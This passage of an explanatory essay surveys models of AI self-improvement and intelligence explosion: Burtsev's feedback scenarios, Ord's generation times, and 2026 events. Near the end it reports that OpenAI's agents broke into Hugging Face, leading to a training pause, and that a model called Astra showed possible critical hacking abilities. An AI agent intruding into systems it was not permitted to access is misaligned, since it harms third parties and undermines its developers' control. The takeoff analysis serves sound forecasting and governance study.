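Fast growth doesn't show that $R$ is above 1. If a company doubles its research effort, gains arrive twice as fast, but so does the extra difficulty, and $R$ stays the same. Slow growth doesn't show that $R$ is below 1 either. Burtsev compared five imaginary futures that differ only in $a$:

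| $a$ | $R$ at the start | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All five futures start with the same ability and the same speed. Each improvement takes half a year to feed back into research, so their curves are identical for the first six months, even though $R$ is already 3.75 in one and zero in another. During that time, someone with only a graph of AI's progress could not tell which future they were in.

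In the second future, $R$ never comes close to 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence 22 years closer. In the third, $R$ rises slightly above 1, then drops back below it well before AGI because good ideas are running out. The brief period above 1 helps bring superintelligence forward from year 96 to year 25.

Burtsev chose these numbers to show what can happen, and nobody has measured $a$, $\chi$ or $\sigma$ directly. Cunningham and co-authors come closest. They used economic methods to find a closely related threshold, and they estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their estimate agrees with the companies' modest speed-ups, though by Burtsev's reasoning a modest speed-up is weak evidence about whether the feedback can sustain itself.

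### How long each round takes

Bostrom's rule and many later models treat self-improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can accelerate to infinity.

Take the version of Bostrom's rule in which each gain makes the next one easier, so that growth is proportional to the square of intelligence. If intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 per half-year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after six months. Now let the same gains arrive in separate steps, each adding the square of the current level:

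| Time | Continuous growth | One step every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | Infinite | 2 |
| 1 year | | 6 |
| 18 months | | 42 |
| 2 years | | 1,806 |

The stepped version grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that growth in steps can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, so they meet the first condition. The total for generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit, so growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvement per generation.

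This generalises the factory problem in Yudkowsky's 1996 sequence, where a six-month manufacturing time removed the infinity. Ord attributes that sequence to Solomonoff, although Solomonoff's artificial researchers grew in number and did not think faster.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, so he expects an explosion to have phases. Growth would start at a human pace, accelerate while AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster but steady exponential once generations can't get any shorter, and eventually level off. An observer in the second phase would see growth rates rising and might conclude that they would rise forever.

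Ord gives the example of ability growing by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If this pattern continues, it does not lead to infinity, although economists' usual equation would suggest that it does. It would still multiply ability about 310 times in a year. He warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would produce a decade of progress each year.

He also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway, because the outcome depends on what happens later. He therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

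### AI working on AI

The oldest idea in this history, Good's expectation that people would use machines to design better machines, has held up well. By 2026 AI companies were doing so every day. Their work most closely resembles Solomonoff's picture, in which artificial researchers join a human community in growing numbers. It also resembles the early stages that Yudkowsky described in 2001, when programmers still do much of the important work.

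The idea of an isolated machine that improves itself has held up less well. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Jiang Zhang, Bing Yuan and Qian Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts to make language models improve their own answers, instructions, memory or code. It reports that most of these loops stop producing gains after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their own mistakes and sometimes make their answers worse. The review found no system in use that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve, although the whole arrangement of models, researchers, computers and tests does keep improving.

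That arrangement can extend beyond a single company. In Burtsev's model, if each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 there and 0.4 at its rival, neither laboratory could sustain the process alone. Together they could, because the further gains total 1.1. In one of his scenarios, a group of laboratories that share their advances goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the sharing laboratories put in less effort. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without a local takeoff, and keeping laboratories apart might slow it.

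The events of 2026 also look little like a single sudden step. Anthropic's index rose very fast, from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, but if this was the start of a takeoff, it was slow enough for people to see it happening and influence its course. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power that researchers used on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but their increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

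None of this rules out a later jump. Yudkowsky firmly predicted only what would follow once an AI could fully improve itself, and Byrnes expects the jump to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built. A smooth rise in how much research language models do is evidence against the view that AI stays useless to researchers until the last moment, but it doesn't show how large an advance the next design will be.
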